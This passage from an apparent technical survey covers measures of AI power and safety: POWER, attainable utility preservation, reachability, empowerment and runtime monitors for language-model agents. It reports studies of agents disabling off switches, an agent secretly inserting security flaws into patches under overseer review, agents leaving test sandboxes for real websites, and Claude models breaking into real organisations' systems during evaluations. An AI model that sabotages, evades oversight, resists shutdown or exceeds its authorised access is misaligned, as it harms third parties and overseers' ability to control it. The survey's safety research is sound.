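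In a small model, we can estimate average attainable utility without deriving it exactly. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) shows that we can draw goals at random, compute the attainable utility of each and average the results. With rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that the average over *n* goals is off by ε or more is at most 2e<sup>−2*n*ε²</sup>. About 18,500 goals are enough for an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence.

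### POWER and irreversibility

If an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, with certainty, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. This is because the agent can collect the same rewards from either state by first moving to the other, with a delay of one step. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) proves a similar bound for longer trips. If neither trip takes more than *k* steps, the attainable utility of any goal, expressed per step, differs by at most 1 − γ<sup>*k*</sup> between the two states. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.01 for one step and about 0.10 for ten.

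At γ = 1, rewards are not discounted for delay, and Turner proves that POWER is equal everywhere in a model whose states can all reach each other. A and C have equal POWER for the same reason, even though an agent in A has to wait for a fault to get to C. When γ is close to 1, a substantial fall in POWER therefore means the agent has lost something it cannot be sure of getting back.

The reverse does not hold. An agent that chooses between two dead ends makes an irreversible choice, but both dead ends have POWER 1/2. The score can stay the same even when the goals the agent can achieve change completely.

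This property also makes POWER a poor measure of gains. At γ = 1, no action increases the agent's expected POWER, because its present POWER already includes everything it could later acquire. If an agent can obtain an administrator's password with certainty, its POWER will barely change when it does. An analyst who wants POWER to reflect the theft has to use a lower γ or treat success as uncertain.

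### Which goals to include

POWER depends on the distribution of goals. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only possible goal is to be at a dead end, the dead end has the maximum POWER. Less extreme choices also change the data agent's scores considerably:

| State | Uniform rewards, γ near 1 | Uniform rewards, γ near 0 | D always worth 0, γ near 1 | D split into ten, γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
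| **A**: running, backup exists | 0.739 | 0.659 | 0.652 | 0.920 |
| **B**: running, no backup | 0.715 | 0.650 | 0.586 | 0.919 |
| **C**: down, backup exists | 0.739 | 0.750 | 0.652 | 0.920 |
| **D**: data lost for good | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.909 |

When γ is near 0, only the next reward matters and the outage ranks first, as it did with empowerment. If no goal gives any reward in D, which rules out goals of destroying the data, deleting the backup lowers attainable utility by 0.065, nearly three times as much as before.

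The last column splits D by error message, as in the counting example, and gives each of the ten messages its own random reward. The drop from losing the data is now only 0.011. The ranking stays the same, unlike the ranking by number of states, because an agent in A can still get to D and choose a message there. But anyone who judged the harm by the size of the drop would think it was negligible.

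Turner and colleagues respond by asking which rankings hold for most ways of reassigning the rewards among the states. They also use this approach in their theorems about power-seeking.

### Options that nobody can find

POWER is calculated as if the agent follows the best policy for each goal, so it counts policies that nobody could find. For example, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that everyone who buys a ticket has the power to win. By this standard, a password offers no protection, because typing the right one is among the agent's possible actions.

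Turner and colleagues raise this objection themselves, using a model in which the agent has an astronomical number of actions. The agent first goes left or right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. Going right gives more POWER because it offers three final states instead of two, but an agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly never find the third or fourth.

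Their solution is to replace the best policy for each goal with the policy the agent would actually use. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the scores are:

| What the agent knows | At the start | After going left | After going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing, so it acts at random** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Everything except the two rare actions** | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| **Everything** | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

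The better position is on the left for the agent with partial knowledge and on the right for the one that knows everything. An agent can also gain this kind of power by learning, even if its surroundings don't change.

The bounded version is more realistic, but it requires predicting what the agent would do for every goal, including goals nobody has given it. As with ability under limited information, the generous version is safer for ruling out threats, and the bounded version is better for deciding whether to rely on an agent.

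### Attainable utility preservation

Designers can also use attainable utility to limit an agent's side effects. They often specify the wrong reward and correct it later, but a correction can't undo permanent damage the agent has already done. To address this, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) propose attainable utility preservation (AUP) in *Conservative Agency*, which penalises the agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. They hope that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will also stay able to pursue the right one.

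Let *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) be the attainable utility of auxiliary goal *i* if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, ∅)|

and the agent maximises *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ · Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, ∅). The division expresses the penalty as a fraction of what the agent could attain after doing nothing, and λ sets its weight. With many uniform random goals and γ near 1, the fraction is about 3% when the data agent deletes the backup in A and 32% when it deletes the last copy in C.

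Relative reachability is a special case that uses reaching each state as an auxiliary goal and counts only losses. AUP allows any goals and also counts gains, in order to discourage the agent from preventing its own shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, disabling the switch increases its attainable utility for nearly every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

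Taking absolute values also prevents a loss on one goal from cancelling a gain on another. If an agent swaps one dead end for another, its POWER stays the same, but the attainable utility of a random goal changes by 1/3 per step on average. The penalty can still be zero when an action has an effect, because each *Q*<sub>*i*</sub> is an expected value. If an action is equally likely to raise or lower every attainable utility by 10, the penalty is zero, but a worst-case measure would count the possible loss.

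### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds, each with one tempting side effect. In four of them the agent got 1 point for reaching a goal square, and in Offset it got the point for rescuing a vase. A hidden score deducted 2 points for the side effect:

- **Options**: pushing a crate into a corner for good
- **Damage**: bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth
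- **Correction**: disabling an off switch that would otherwise end the episode after two steps
- **Offset**: putting the rescued vase back on the belt to break
- **Interference**: stopping a pallet on its way to a person

Each trial used 30 auxiliary goals drawn at random, with γ set to 0.996 and λ to 0.67. Most agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. The agent with no penalty and one version of AUP learned by trial and error instead.

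| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No penalty** | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| **Relative reachability, inaction baseline** | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| **AUP** | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| **AUP, learned by trial and error** | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| **AUP, counting only losses** | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
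| **AUP, inaction baseline** | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| **AUP, starting-state baseline** | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The trial-and-error version fails Correction because it compares actions over a single step. After one idle step, the agent could still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it immediately seems to gain only one step of activity. For a goal of staying switched on, the penalty is therefore 1, whereas comparing with being permanently off would give 250. The planning version avoids this by simulating several idle steps before comparing the results.

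The penalty also discourages finishing the task. Reaching the goal square ends the episode, which reduces every attainable utility to zero, so the reward for success is only 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes.

These results support counting gains and using the stepwise baseline more than they support replacing states with goals. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests with those two changes. A finding more specific to attainable utility is that five random auxiliary goals were enough in Options, although none of them was about the crate. This suggests that an action that ruins one goal tends to affect many others.

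### A larger test

The follow-up paper instead used SafeLife, a suite of game levels based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The levels have billions of possible states, and a small disturbance can spread chaotically. Depending on the task, the agent gets points for building grey patterns or removing red ones. Green cells don't affect its reward, but the side-effect score measures how much their final arrangement differs from what it would have been without the agent.

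Learning attainable utilities for many random goals would have taken far too long at this scale, so Turner and colleagues used only one. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each view of the game into a single number. That number became the auxiliary reward, although nobody had chosen what it should represent. The agent spent a million steps learning to estimate the attainable utility of this goal, then trained on its task with the penalty. The comparison was with the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a penalty:

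| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| **Build grey patterns** | Higher | 28% |
| **Build grey patterns among more green cells** | Lower | 63% |
| **Build grey patterns while new yellow cells appear at random** | 111% | 39% |
| **Remove red patterns** | About the same | About 75% |

An agent with a simpler penalty, on any difference from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent in the second and fourth tasks but earned less reward. It usually earned nothing when yellow cells appeared at random.

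AUP clearly reduced side effects, but why it worked is only partly understood. If it works by preserving the agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals, adding auxiliary goals should help, as it did in the grid worlds. In SafeLife, four or eight goals did worse than one, and the researchers could not explain why. They suspect that the penalty also made the task easier to learn, which would explain the higher rewards. The size of the benefit also varied. In further runs of the first task, AUP with the same default settings caused just over half as many side effects as PPO.

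### From goals to overseers

AUP is difficult to use in practice because it requires computing attainable utilities and choosing λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, May 2026) addresses both problems. It replaces the attainable utilities with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models that review a proposed action. The penalty is the total difference between the scores for that action and the scores for a safe default. The agent chooses the action that maximizes its own preference minus λ times the penalty.

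The method adjusts λ after every decision:

λ<sub>*t*+1</sub> = λ<sub>*t*</sub> + η(ℓ<sub>*t*</sub> − α)

Here ℓ<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 if the action caused harm and 0 if not, α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η is the step size. The weight λ rises after a harmful action and falls gradually otherwise. Once λ is high enough, the penalty outweighs any advantage and the agent always chooses the default, so λ cannot rise much further. Since λ reflects how far the number of harmful actions has exceeded the target, that excess is also limited, and it shrinks towards zero as a share of all decisions.

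The guarantee does not require probabilities for disturbances and holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. But it requires a default action that never causes harm, overseers that score every other action differently from the default, and reliable reports of whether harm occurred. Overman and Bayati show that limited delays and unbiased errors in those reports only slow progress toward the target.

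The main test used 300 real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each issue, with high, medium and low effort. Half the time, on average, the agent had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the high-effort patch. Ten Claude Haiku 4.5 overseers scored each patch after seeing it with four random files from the project. The low-effort patch was the default.

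| Selection rule | Flawed patches accepted | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| **Always low effort** | 0% | 12.0% |
| **Target of 5%** | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| **Target of 10%** | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| **Target of 25%** | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| **Always high effort** | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of harm stayed close to the target or below it, but the rule for adjusting λ would largely ensure this even with poor overseers. A better test of the overseers is how many issues the method solves at a given rate of harm. Choosing the high-effort patch for one in eleven issues, picked at random, and the low-effort patch for the rest would also accept 5% flawed patches and would solve about 13.5% of issues. Across the targets tested, using the overseers' scores solves between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points more issues than random selection of this kind would.

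The lottery only works if someone knows the rate of sabotage in advance, whereas the adaptive method can respond when the rate changes. When the probability of sabotage jumped from 20% to 80%, the adaptive method accepted 6.1% flawed patches during the bad period, against a target of 5%. A majority vote with an adjustable threshold accepted 18.2%.

In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text game from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark of ethical choices, a 10% target reduced violations from 21.5% to 10.9% of steps and the average reward from 54 to 49. Overman and Bayati also compared the method with AUP at a fixed λ, in a grid world where the risk of harming wildlife changes with the seasons. Both methods used attainable utilities as scores. At almost the same rate of harm, about 23%, the adaptive version earned a reward of 70 and the fixed one 62.

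With arbitrary scores, the penalty measures how differently the overseers rate an action and the default, instead of what the agent could go on to achieve, so it is a method of supervision, not a definition of control. The method also limits a long-run average, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is less suited to very rare catastrophes. A 5% target allows about 15 harmful actions in 300 decisions, but the data agent can destroy the data with one deletion in C.

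## Estimating these quantities for large systems and language-model agents

The data agent has four states, so we can work out its sets and scores by hand. Most real systems have far too many states for that. If a few continuous variables describe a system, an analyst can lay a grid over them and treat each grid point as a state. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion. At four bytes per point, a table of values for six variables takes four terabytes, and each further variable multiplies that by 100. Forty yes-or-no facts, such as whether a given file exists or whether an agent holds a given permission, also give about 1.1 trillion states.

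Heim and Spröwitz put the practical limit at six to ten variables, even for special classes of system that allow faster methods. Larger systems need approximations, and the safer kind depends on the set being estimated. An inner approximation of a viability kernel contains only states that belong to the kernel, so people can rely on it. An outer approximation contains every state that belongs to a set and possibly some that do not, so it is the cautious choice for the set of states from which an agent could cause a disaster.

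### Grids, neural networks and samples

The Saint-Pierre algorithm adapts the removal procedure to continuous systems. As Kittel and colleagues describe it, the algorithm covers the safe set with a grid. For each grid point and action, it follows the direction of motion for a short time and counts every grid point near where it arrives as a possible next state. It then removes points whose possible next states have all been removed, and repeats this until there are no more points to remove.

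Counting nearby points ensures the result approaches the true kernel as the grid and time step shrink. But on any actual grid, the result is generally an outer approximation, so the vehicle that needs 25 m to stop might count as safe at 24 m.

Neural networks can replace the grid. *DeepReach*, which *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) builds on, trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation as closely as possible at randomly chosen states. The network is built so that its value is exactly right at the final time, and training gradually extends the solution backwards from there. For complex systems, DeepReach needs a lot of data to find the edge of the set accurately. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate results on problems with up to 80 dimensions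 and applies its method to a racing car whose sensor readings have over 16,000 dimensions.

These methods do not guarantee a correct result for any individual state. Training reduces the average error, which can be tiny even if the network is badly wrong in a region that few samples covered. An error near the edge of the set can also cause an unsafe state to be classified as safe.

Sampling needs no equations at all, because the analyst simply runs the system many times and records what happens. In *GenCtrl*, a toolkit from Apple, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) work out how many runs are enough. Sort the outcomes into *N* categories, and let *p* be the smallest probability worth detecting. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the sample includes every category at least that likely if the number of runs *m* satisfies

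*m* ≥ max(*N*, log(δ/*N*) / log(1 − *p*))

With two categories, "safe" and "unsafe", 368 runs are enough to detect with 95% confidence outcomes that have a probability of 1%. Detecting outcomes with a probability of one in 10,000 takes about 37,000 runs.

The guarantee holds only for the distribution of inputs the analyst sampled, and an attacker does not choose inputs at random. If one prompt in a billion makes the data agent delete its last backup, 37,000 random prompts will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who knows the prompt needs only one attempt. Sampling therefore gives an inner approximation of the possible reachable set, which shows some of the outcomes that can happen but cannot rule out others.

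### Robots that learn their own states

A robot that sees through a camera has no convenient list of variables to describe its situation. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) have the robot learn one. A neural network called a world model compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a *latent state*, and predicts how actions change it. A classifier learns which latent states represent failures, such as spilt sweets. The robot then learns a value function by trying out actions inside the world model, so this step requires no real spills.

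The first test was a simulated car avoiding an obstacle. The car's true state has only three variables, so the researchers could compare the learned answer with an exact one computed on a grid. Using images and a latent state of 544 numbers, the method wrongly classified 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. Of 250 starting states from which the car could stay safe, the method kept it safe in 240.

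In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The method cut the share of runs with a fallen block from 36% to 20%. When a real arm picked up an open bag of sweets, the method reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6% compared with a deliberately weak policy acting alone.

These results depend on an accurate world model. Nakamura and colleagues trained one model on data without right turns, and it classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. That error is cautious, but Cao and Bansal (2026) show a dangerous one in *When World Models Lie*. They added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training, and existing safety filters failed to prevent a collision. One of these filters becomes cautious when several predictions disagree, but here the predictions were wrong and largely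 agreed.

Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each predicted latent state with the one it infers from the next image. If recent errors are large, it considers a wider range of possible states and plans for the worst of them. It adjusts the width of this range after each step, much as Overman and Bayati's method adjusts λ. The guarantee limits how often prediction errors exceed the range, if the new run resembles the calibration runs. It doesn't guarantee that the robot stays safe, and the filter can detect the slippery zone only once the car is in it.

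### Guardrails for language-model agents

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) describes ReGuard, which estimates the viability kernel for an AI agent. When a proposed action would take the system out of the estimated kernel, ReGuard replaces it with one intended to recover. Most guardrails for language models instead block outputs that look harmful, which does not help when, for example, a car is already heading for a wall.

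They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to steer a simulated car using only a written description of the scene. When each system did all the steering, the results were:

| System | Reached the goal safely | Hit something or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter that knows the car's true state** | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| **ReGuard** | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| **Model trained on an AI judge's safety ratings** | 44.4% | 55.6% |
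| **GPT-5, minimal thinking** | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| **GPT-4o** | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The comparison with GPT-5 and GPT-4o is weak evidence about today's models, because neither was trained on the task and both are no longer current. ReGuard's own errors are more informative. It classified only 56% of the actions after which its recovery failed as unsafe. Its estimated kernel is therefore too large, which is dangerous because it counts some unsafe states as safe.

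Pandya and colleagues also tested a monitor that predicts only whether the next action will cause a failure, which amounts to checking the safe set rather than its viability kernel. Pairing this monitor with a good recovery policy barely helped, because its warnings often came too late to prevent a crash.

In a shopping task, the agent could remove at most five items to bring a cart under a $50 budget. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, the same as GPT-4o. When it could only give advice, its warnings to a simulated driver, played by another language model, raised the share of safe arrivals from 44.9% to 64.2%. The main obstacle to wider use is that training requires a reliable simulator of the consequences of actions, which many kinds of agent lack.

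An analyst can estimate a model from an agent's logs instead, but the logs may omit the dangerous events. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) demonstrates this in a small file system. Each state records whether the agent is in a protected directory, can write files, has confirmation, and has already issued a destructive command. One baseline treats the transition probabilities estimated from the logs as exact, so it gives unlogged hazards a probability of zero and certifies that there is no risk. An adversary still caused harm in every repetition of the test.

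The paper's shield blocks forbidden commands and asks the agent to choose again. This raised task success from 3.3% to 38.7% for a 3-billion-parameter language model, because the model went back and obtained the confirmation it had skipped. Under the strictest setting, a 1.5-billion-parameter model always began with a forbidden command and never completed the task, although it always halted safely.

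### What users can make a model write

The system under analysis can also be the language model itself, with its text as the outcome. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) treat writing as motion through the model's internal representation. The exact state grows with every word, because it includes a record of all the text so far. They replace it with a latent state *z* of fixed size and ignore the randomness in how the model picks words. A correction *u* can then steer the text away from harmful content:

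*z*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *f*(*z*<sub>*t*</sub> + *u*<sub>*t*</sub>)

The simplification makes the calculation feasible, but a guarantee about the simpler system does not necessarily cover unlikely words the real model might output.

Cheng and colleagues ask how much control users have over a model's output. In one experiment, a simulated user requested a story with a formality score between 0 and 1, then told the model after each attempt whether it was too formal or too informal. A score counted as controllable if the user could obtain it from at least 90% of opening conversations. Two of three small models covered the whole range within five turns when the first request included five examples, but none did so without examples.

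A model that can produce outputs across the whole range may still fail to produce the one requested. Without examples, even a model with 14 billion parameters missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, while random scores would miss by 0.33. Image models had similar trouble with counting. The best one tested was typically off by 3.5 objects when the requested number was between 0 and 20.

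In these experiments the user is the controller and the model is the system being controlled, whereas in the data example the AI agent is the controller. One kind of control can be large while the other is small. If the data agent could output only "wait" and "delete the backup", its set of reachable outputs would be tiny, but one of them would destroy the data in state C (service down, backup exists). A chatbot without tools can write almost anything but can't change the company's data unless someone acts on what it writes.

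### How much influence agents have

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces EELMA, a method for estimating empowerment from records of agents' behavior. EELMA trains neural networks to score how well a later observation fits the present one, with and without knowledge of the agent's action. The difference between the scores estimates how much information the action carries about the later observation. EELMA estimates effective empowerment, which depends on how the agent actually behaves, so a low estimate may only mean that the agent didn't use the influence it had.

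In two puzzles small enough for an exact calculation, EELMA's estimates ranked states in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. When the researchers described the same grid-world states in different words, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for a method that counts each wording as a new state.

The researchers then tested agents on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. On three of the four sites, agents with higher empowerment did better at their tasks, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. The shopping site showed no such relationship, perhaps because the hard part there was reasoning about prices. In a customer-service test where all the models did badly, the smaller ones scored higher on empowerment because they invented invalid commands and received many different error messages. The same problem arose when we split state D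 by error message.

A further experiment examined power more directly by requiring agents to find a username and password on a website before they could carry out 182 administrative tasks. GPT-4o logged in 137 times when it could remember its previous step, but never without that memory. Entering valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, while invalid attempts scored −0.09. The true quantity can't be negative, so the estimates contain some error. Still, the gap suggests that a monitor wouldn't need a list of forbidden actions to notice an agent gaining access, a change that POWER at γ = 1 would not detect.

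The Qwen2.5-32B model had high empowerment on the simulated Reddit site although it did poorly at the tasks. In 40% of its runs there, the agent left the simulation and visited real websites. Song and colleagues regard the resulting score as artificially high, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict task success. For safety purposes, the score was useful because it pointed to places the agent could reach outside the intended test.

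### A viability index for running agents

An agent's behaviour can also change after its release. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) propose governing agents at run time with a *viability index*. They point out that checking each action separately can miss dangerous sequences. For example, five transfers of $4,800 in a row to the same account may be an attempt to stay under a reporting limit, even though a single one may be normal.

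Their rule allows an action *x* only if

*S*(*x*) ≥ *U*(*x*) + *SB*(*x*) + *RG*(*x*) + ε

*S* estimates the agent's capacity to act correctly, based on the available evidence. The other terms estimate risks that are hard to see in a single action: *U* covers changes in the agent's behaviour, *SB* covers unequal treatment of different groups, and *RG* covers patterns across several actions. The safety margin is ε. The index runs from −1 to +1 and measures the gap between capacity and estimated risk.

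A straight line through the index's recent values predicts when the agent will leave the acceptable region. For example, if the index falls from 0.6 to 0.4 over ten actions, the line reaches zero after another 20. The system can then tighten the agent's limits or stop the agent, but it can't loosen the limits.

Marín and Chaudhary prove that the system always has an allowed response, but this follows from always allowing it to stop the agent. Stopping can be unsafe, for example when the data agent is in state B (running, no backup). The claim that tightening alone can keep an agent within acceptable limits is only a hypothesis. The forecast assumes a gradual decline, so it may give no warning of a sudden failure, such as a deletion in C.

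Marín and Chaudhary compare the proposal with a published list of agent failures and work through two attacks mathematically, but they leave quantitative evaluation to later work. It is therefore unknown how many failures the index would catch or how often it would raise false alarms. Despite the index's name, a high value also does not show that an agent is inside a viability kernel, because nobody has calculated whether any policy can keep the agent within the limits.

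### When the testers' model was wrong

Even an exact calculation gives the wrong answer if the model of the system leaves out something the system can do. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, Claude's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

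In the testers' model, the possible reachable set contained only simulated machines, but the actual set also contained real systems on the internet. No calculation with the model could have revealed this difference, because the model's list of what could happen left those systems out. The table for the data agent would have the same flaw if it omitted the action of deleting the backup.

Anthropic published its first account of the matter, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, on 30 July 2026. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which built the tests, had known about the open connection. A review of 141,006 test runs found six in which a model had broken into real systems, at three organisations. A random sample of 368 runs, enough to detect a 1% risk, would have had less than a 2% chance of including any of the six.

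The review also missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in them, dating from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or greater severity. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

A reachable set can include outcomes that neither the testers nor the agent has in mind. In one incident, an agent's actions affected 15 real systems, including one at a security company that had no part in the exercise. Listing only the agent's intended targets would miss such effects.

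The reachable set only partly explains these incidents, because two models that could both reach real systems behaved differently. One stopped when it realised that its target was real, while the other kept attacking a company it had recognised as real. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented them, but its later assessment also found that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly.

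Two other cases from 2026 show different ways for a test to go wrong. In the first, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, but the model took unauthorised actions. In the second, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment that was less secure than the testers thought, through a previously unknown software vulnerability.

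### What an evaluator could report today

An evaluator can already report a lower bound on what an agent can reach, because any outcome the agent has brought about in a test belongs in its possible reachable set. The evaluator should also report which tools the agent had, how many steps it took and how often it succeeded. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that an outcome is out of reach. For example, GPT-4o seemed unable to log in to the administrative website until the researchers let it remember one previous step.

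An upper bound requires limits on access that someone has checked. An instruction not to use the internet, or a statement that there is no connection, is not such a limit. Anthropic concluded that checking every possible route to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

For the data agent, the company could remove the agent account's permission to delete backups, then try the delete command from that account to confirm that the storage system refuses it. The smaller reachable set found earlier for an agent without this permission, {A, C} from A, is then an upper bound if the agent has no other way to delete the backup. The report should state that condition, because a stolen password or an unknown vulnerability would invalidate the bound.

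The evaluator should list any outcome between the two bounds as unknown. A learned value function or a high empowerment score can help the evaluator choose which of these outcomes to test next, but a low estimated risk does not justify removing an outcome from the list.

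## Deciding whether an action seeks power

Calling an action power-seeking can mean classifying the action or predicting that a system will take it. Classifying the action requires only a model and a measure of power, but predicting it also requires some knowledge of the system's goals or of how training shaped the system.

### Labelling an action

Turner and colleagues label an action by comparing the expected POWER of the next state with what an alternative would give. The same comparison works with other measures. For the data agent in state A (running, backup exists), waiting and deleting the backup compare as follows:

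| Measure | After waiting | After deleting the backup |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible reachable set** | All four states | All four states |
| **Guaranteed reachable set** | {A, B}, or all four states after a fault | {B} |
| **Robust kernel of "the data exist"** | Inside | Outside |
| **Expected one-step empowerment** | 1.06 bits | 0.9 bits |
| **Expected POWER, γ near 1** | 0.739 | 0.715 |

The expected values account for the possible fault while the agent waits. For example, expected empowerment after waiting is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.585, or about 1.06 bits.

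The two actions tie on the possible reachable set, but under every other measure the agent loses power by deleting the backup. Waiting is therefore the power-seeking action of the two, although it is harmless. A monitor that looked only for power-seeking would miss the deletion, which is the dangerous action.

Whether an action counts as seeking power under the kernel test depends on the condition chosen. If the condition is that no backup exists, the safe set is {B, D}. The agent can stay in that set forever once it has deleted the backup, so deleting, unlike waiting, takes it into the kernel for that condition.

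The measures agree less well in state C (down, backup exists). Leaving the service down gives the agent more one-step empowerment than restoring it (1.585 bits versus 1 bit) and a larger guaranteed reachable set (four states versus two). POWER is the same either way when γ is close to 1. Whether an agent that prolongs an outage is seeking power therefore depends on the measure.

Whether an action counts as power-seeking also depends on what happens if the agent declines. Suppose an agent can steal an administrator's password. If it could do so just as easily tomorrow, then at γ = 1 stealing it today gives the agent no more POWER than waiting. If today is its only chance, declining leaves it with less POWER, and the theft counts as power-seeking.

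### From options to behaviour

A reachable set does not include a system's goals, so it cannot show which of the available actions the system will take. Gallow (2024) proves in *Instrumental Divergence* that if two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many goals favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. Predicting the system's choice therefore requires a way to compare how many goals favour each action, or how likely those goals are.

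Turner and colleagues compare them by symmetry. Suppose an agent can let people switch it off, which leaves it in state O for ever, or keep running and then settle permanently in either X or Y. Delays don't matter to it. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any goal for which shutdown is strictly best, so that O has a higher reward than X or Y.
2. Swap the rewards of O and X. Now X has the highest reward, so the new goal favours staying on.
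3. Swapping again restores the original goal, so two different goals that favour shutdown never turn into the same goal that favours staying on.
4. Among all the ways of assigning these three rewards to the three states, at least as many therefore favour staying on as favour shutdown.

If the rewards are all different, there are six assignments, of which four favour staying on and two favour shutdown. If the agent could settle in any of a hundred states instead of two, only one assignment in 101 would favour shutdown.

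Turner and colleagues call the set of all reassignments of a goal its *orbit*. They say optimal policies "tend to" take one action over another if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first as favour the second. This is a fact about the environment and requires no probability distribution over goals, unless it is used as a forecast. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be likelier than others in practice.

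The general theorem requires that the futures available after the first action include a copy of those available after the second, with some pairs of states swapped. It also requires that the agent have no other way to reach the states that the two actions lead to. Random events often break the first condition, because the copy has to match the probabilities too.

For agents that care only about their long-run average reward, we need only compare the patterns they could settle into. In Pac-Man, death leads to a single final screen, while survival keeps thousands of long-run patterns open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, though most are unrelated to the game's usual score. The result concerns where an agent ends up, not its route, so a robot that tends not to stop forever in the centre of a room may well still walk through it.

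For the data agent, swapping the rewards of C and D shows that losing the data is the best long-run outcome in at most half of each orbit. With independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1, it is the best outcome for about 35% of goals. Deleting the backup in A is the best next move for only about 21%, because for some goals it is better to wait for an outage and delete the last copy then, which takes just as long on average. If γ is close to 0, only the next reward matters, and deleting is best for exactly half of all goals.

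These percentages would be poor forecasts for a real agent, because real backup systems aren't given random goals. But they show that labeling an action as power-seeking or not can be a poor guide to whether an agent will take it. Deleting the backup gives up POWER at both discount rates, yet a short-sighted agent is as likely to delete it as not.

### When more power is a detour

An agent pursuing a random goal can be more likely to choose the position with less POWER. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and the other to a state with POWER 2/3. With uniform random rewards, the first action is optimal for 1/3 of goals and the second for 2/3.

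The agent can reach any of three final states from the first state, but only two of them from the second. It needs the first state only if it prefers the final state that it can't reach from the second. Otherwise, passing through the state with more options is a detour. Similarly, an agent that can finish its task with ordinary access has no reason to spend time obtaining an administrator's password.

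POWER averages how well the agent could do over all goals, so large gains on a few goals can raise it. The share of goals that favour an action ignores the size of the gains. Both problems come from compressing many goals into one number, as does the limit Tarsney proved, that no complete ranking of power predicts every agent's choices.

### Objections to counting goals

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that many would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Arguments for existential risk depend on the third claim, while Turner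 and colleagues' theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown.

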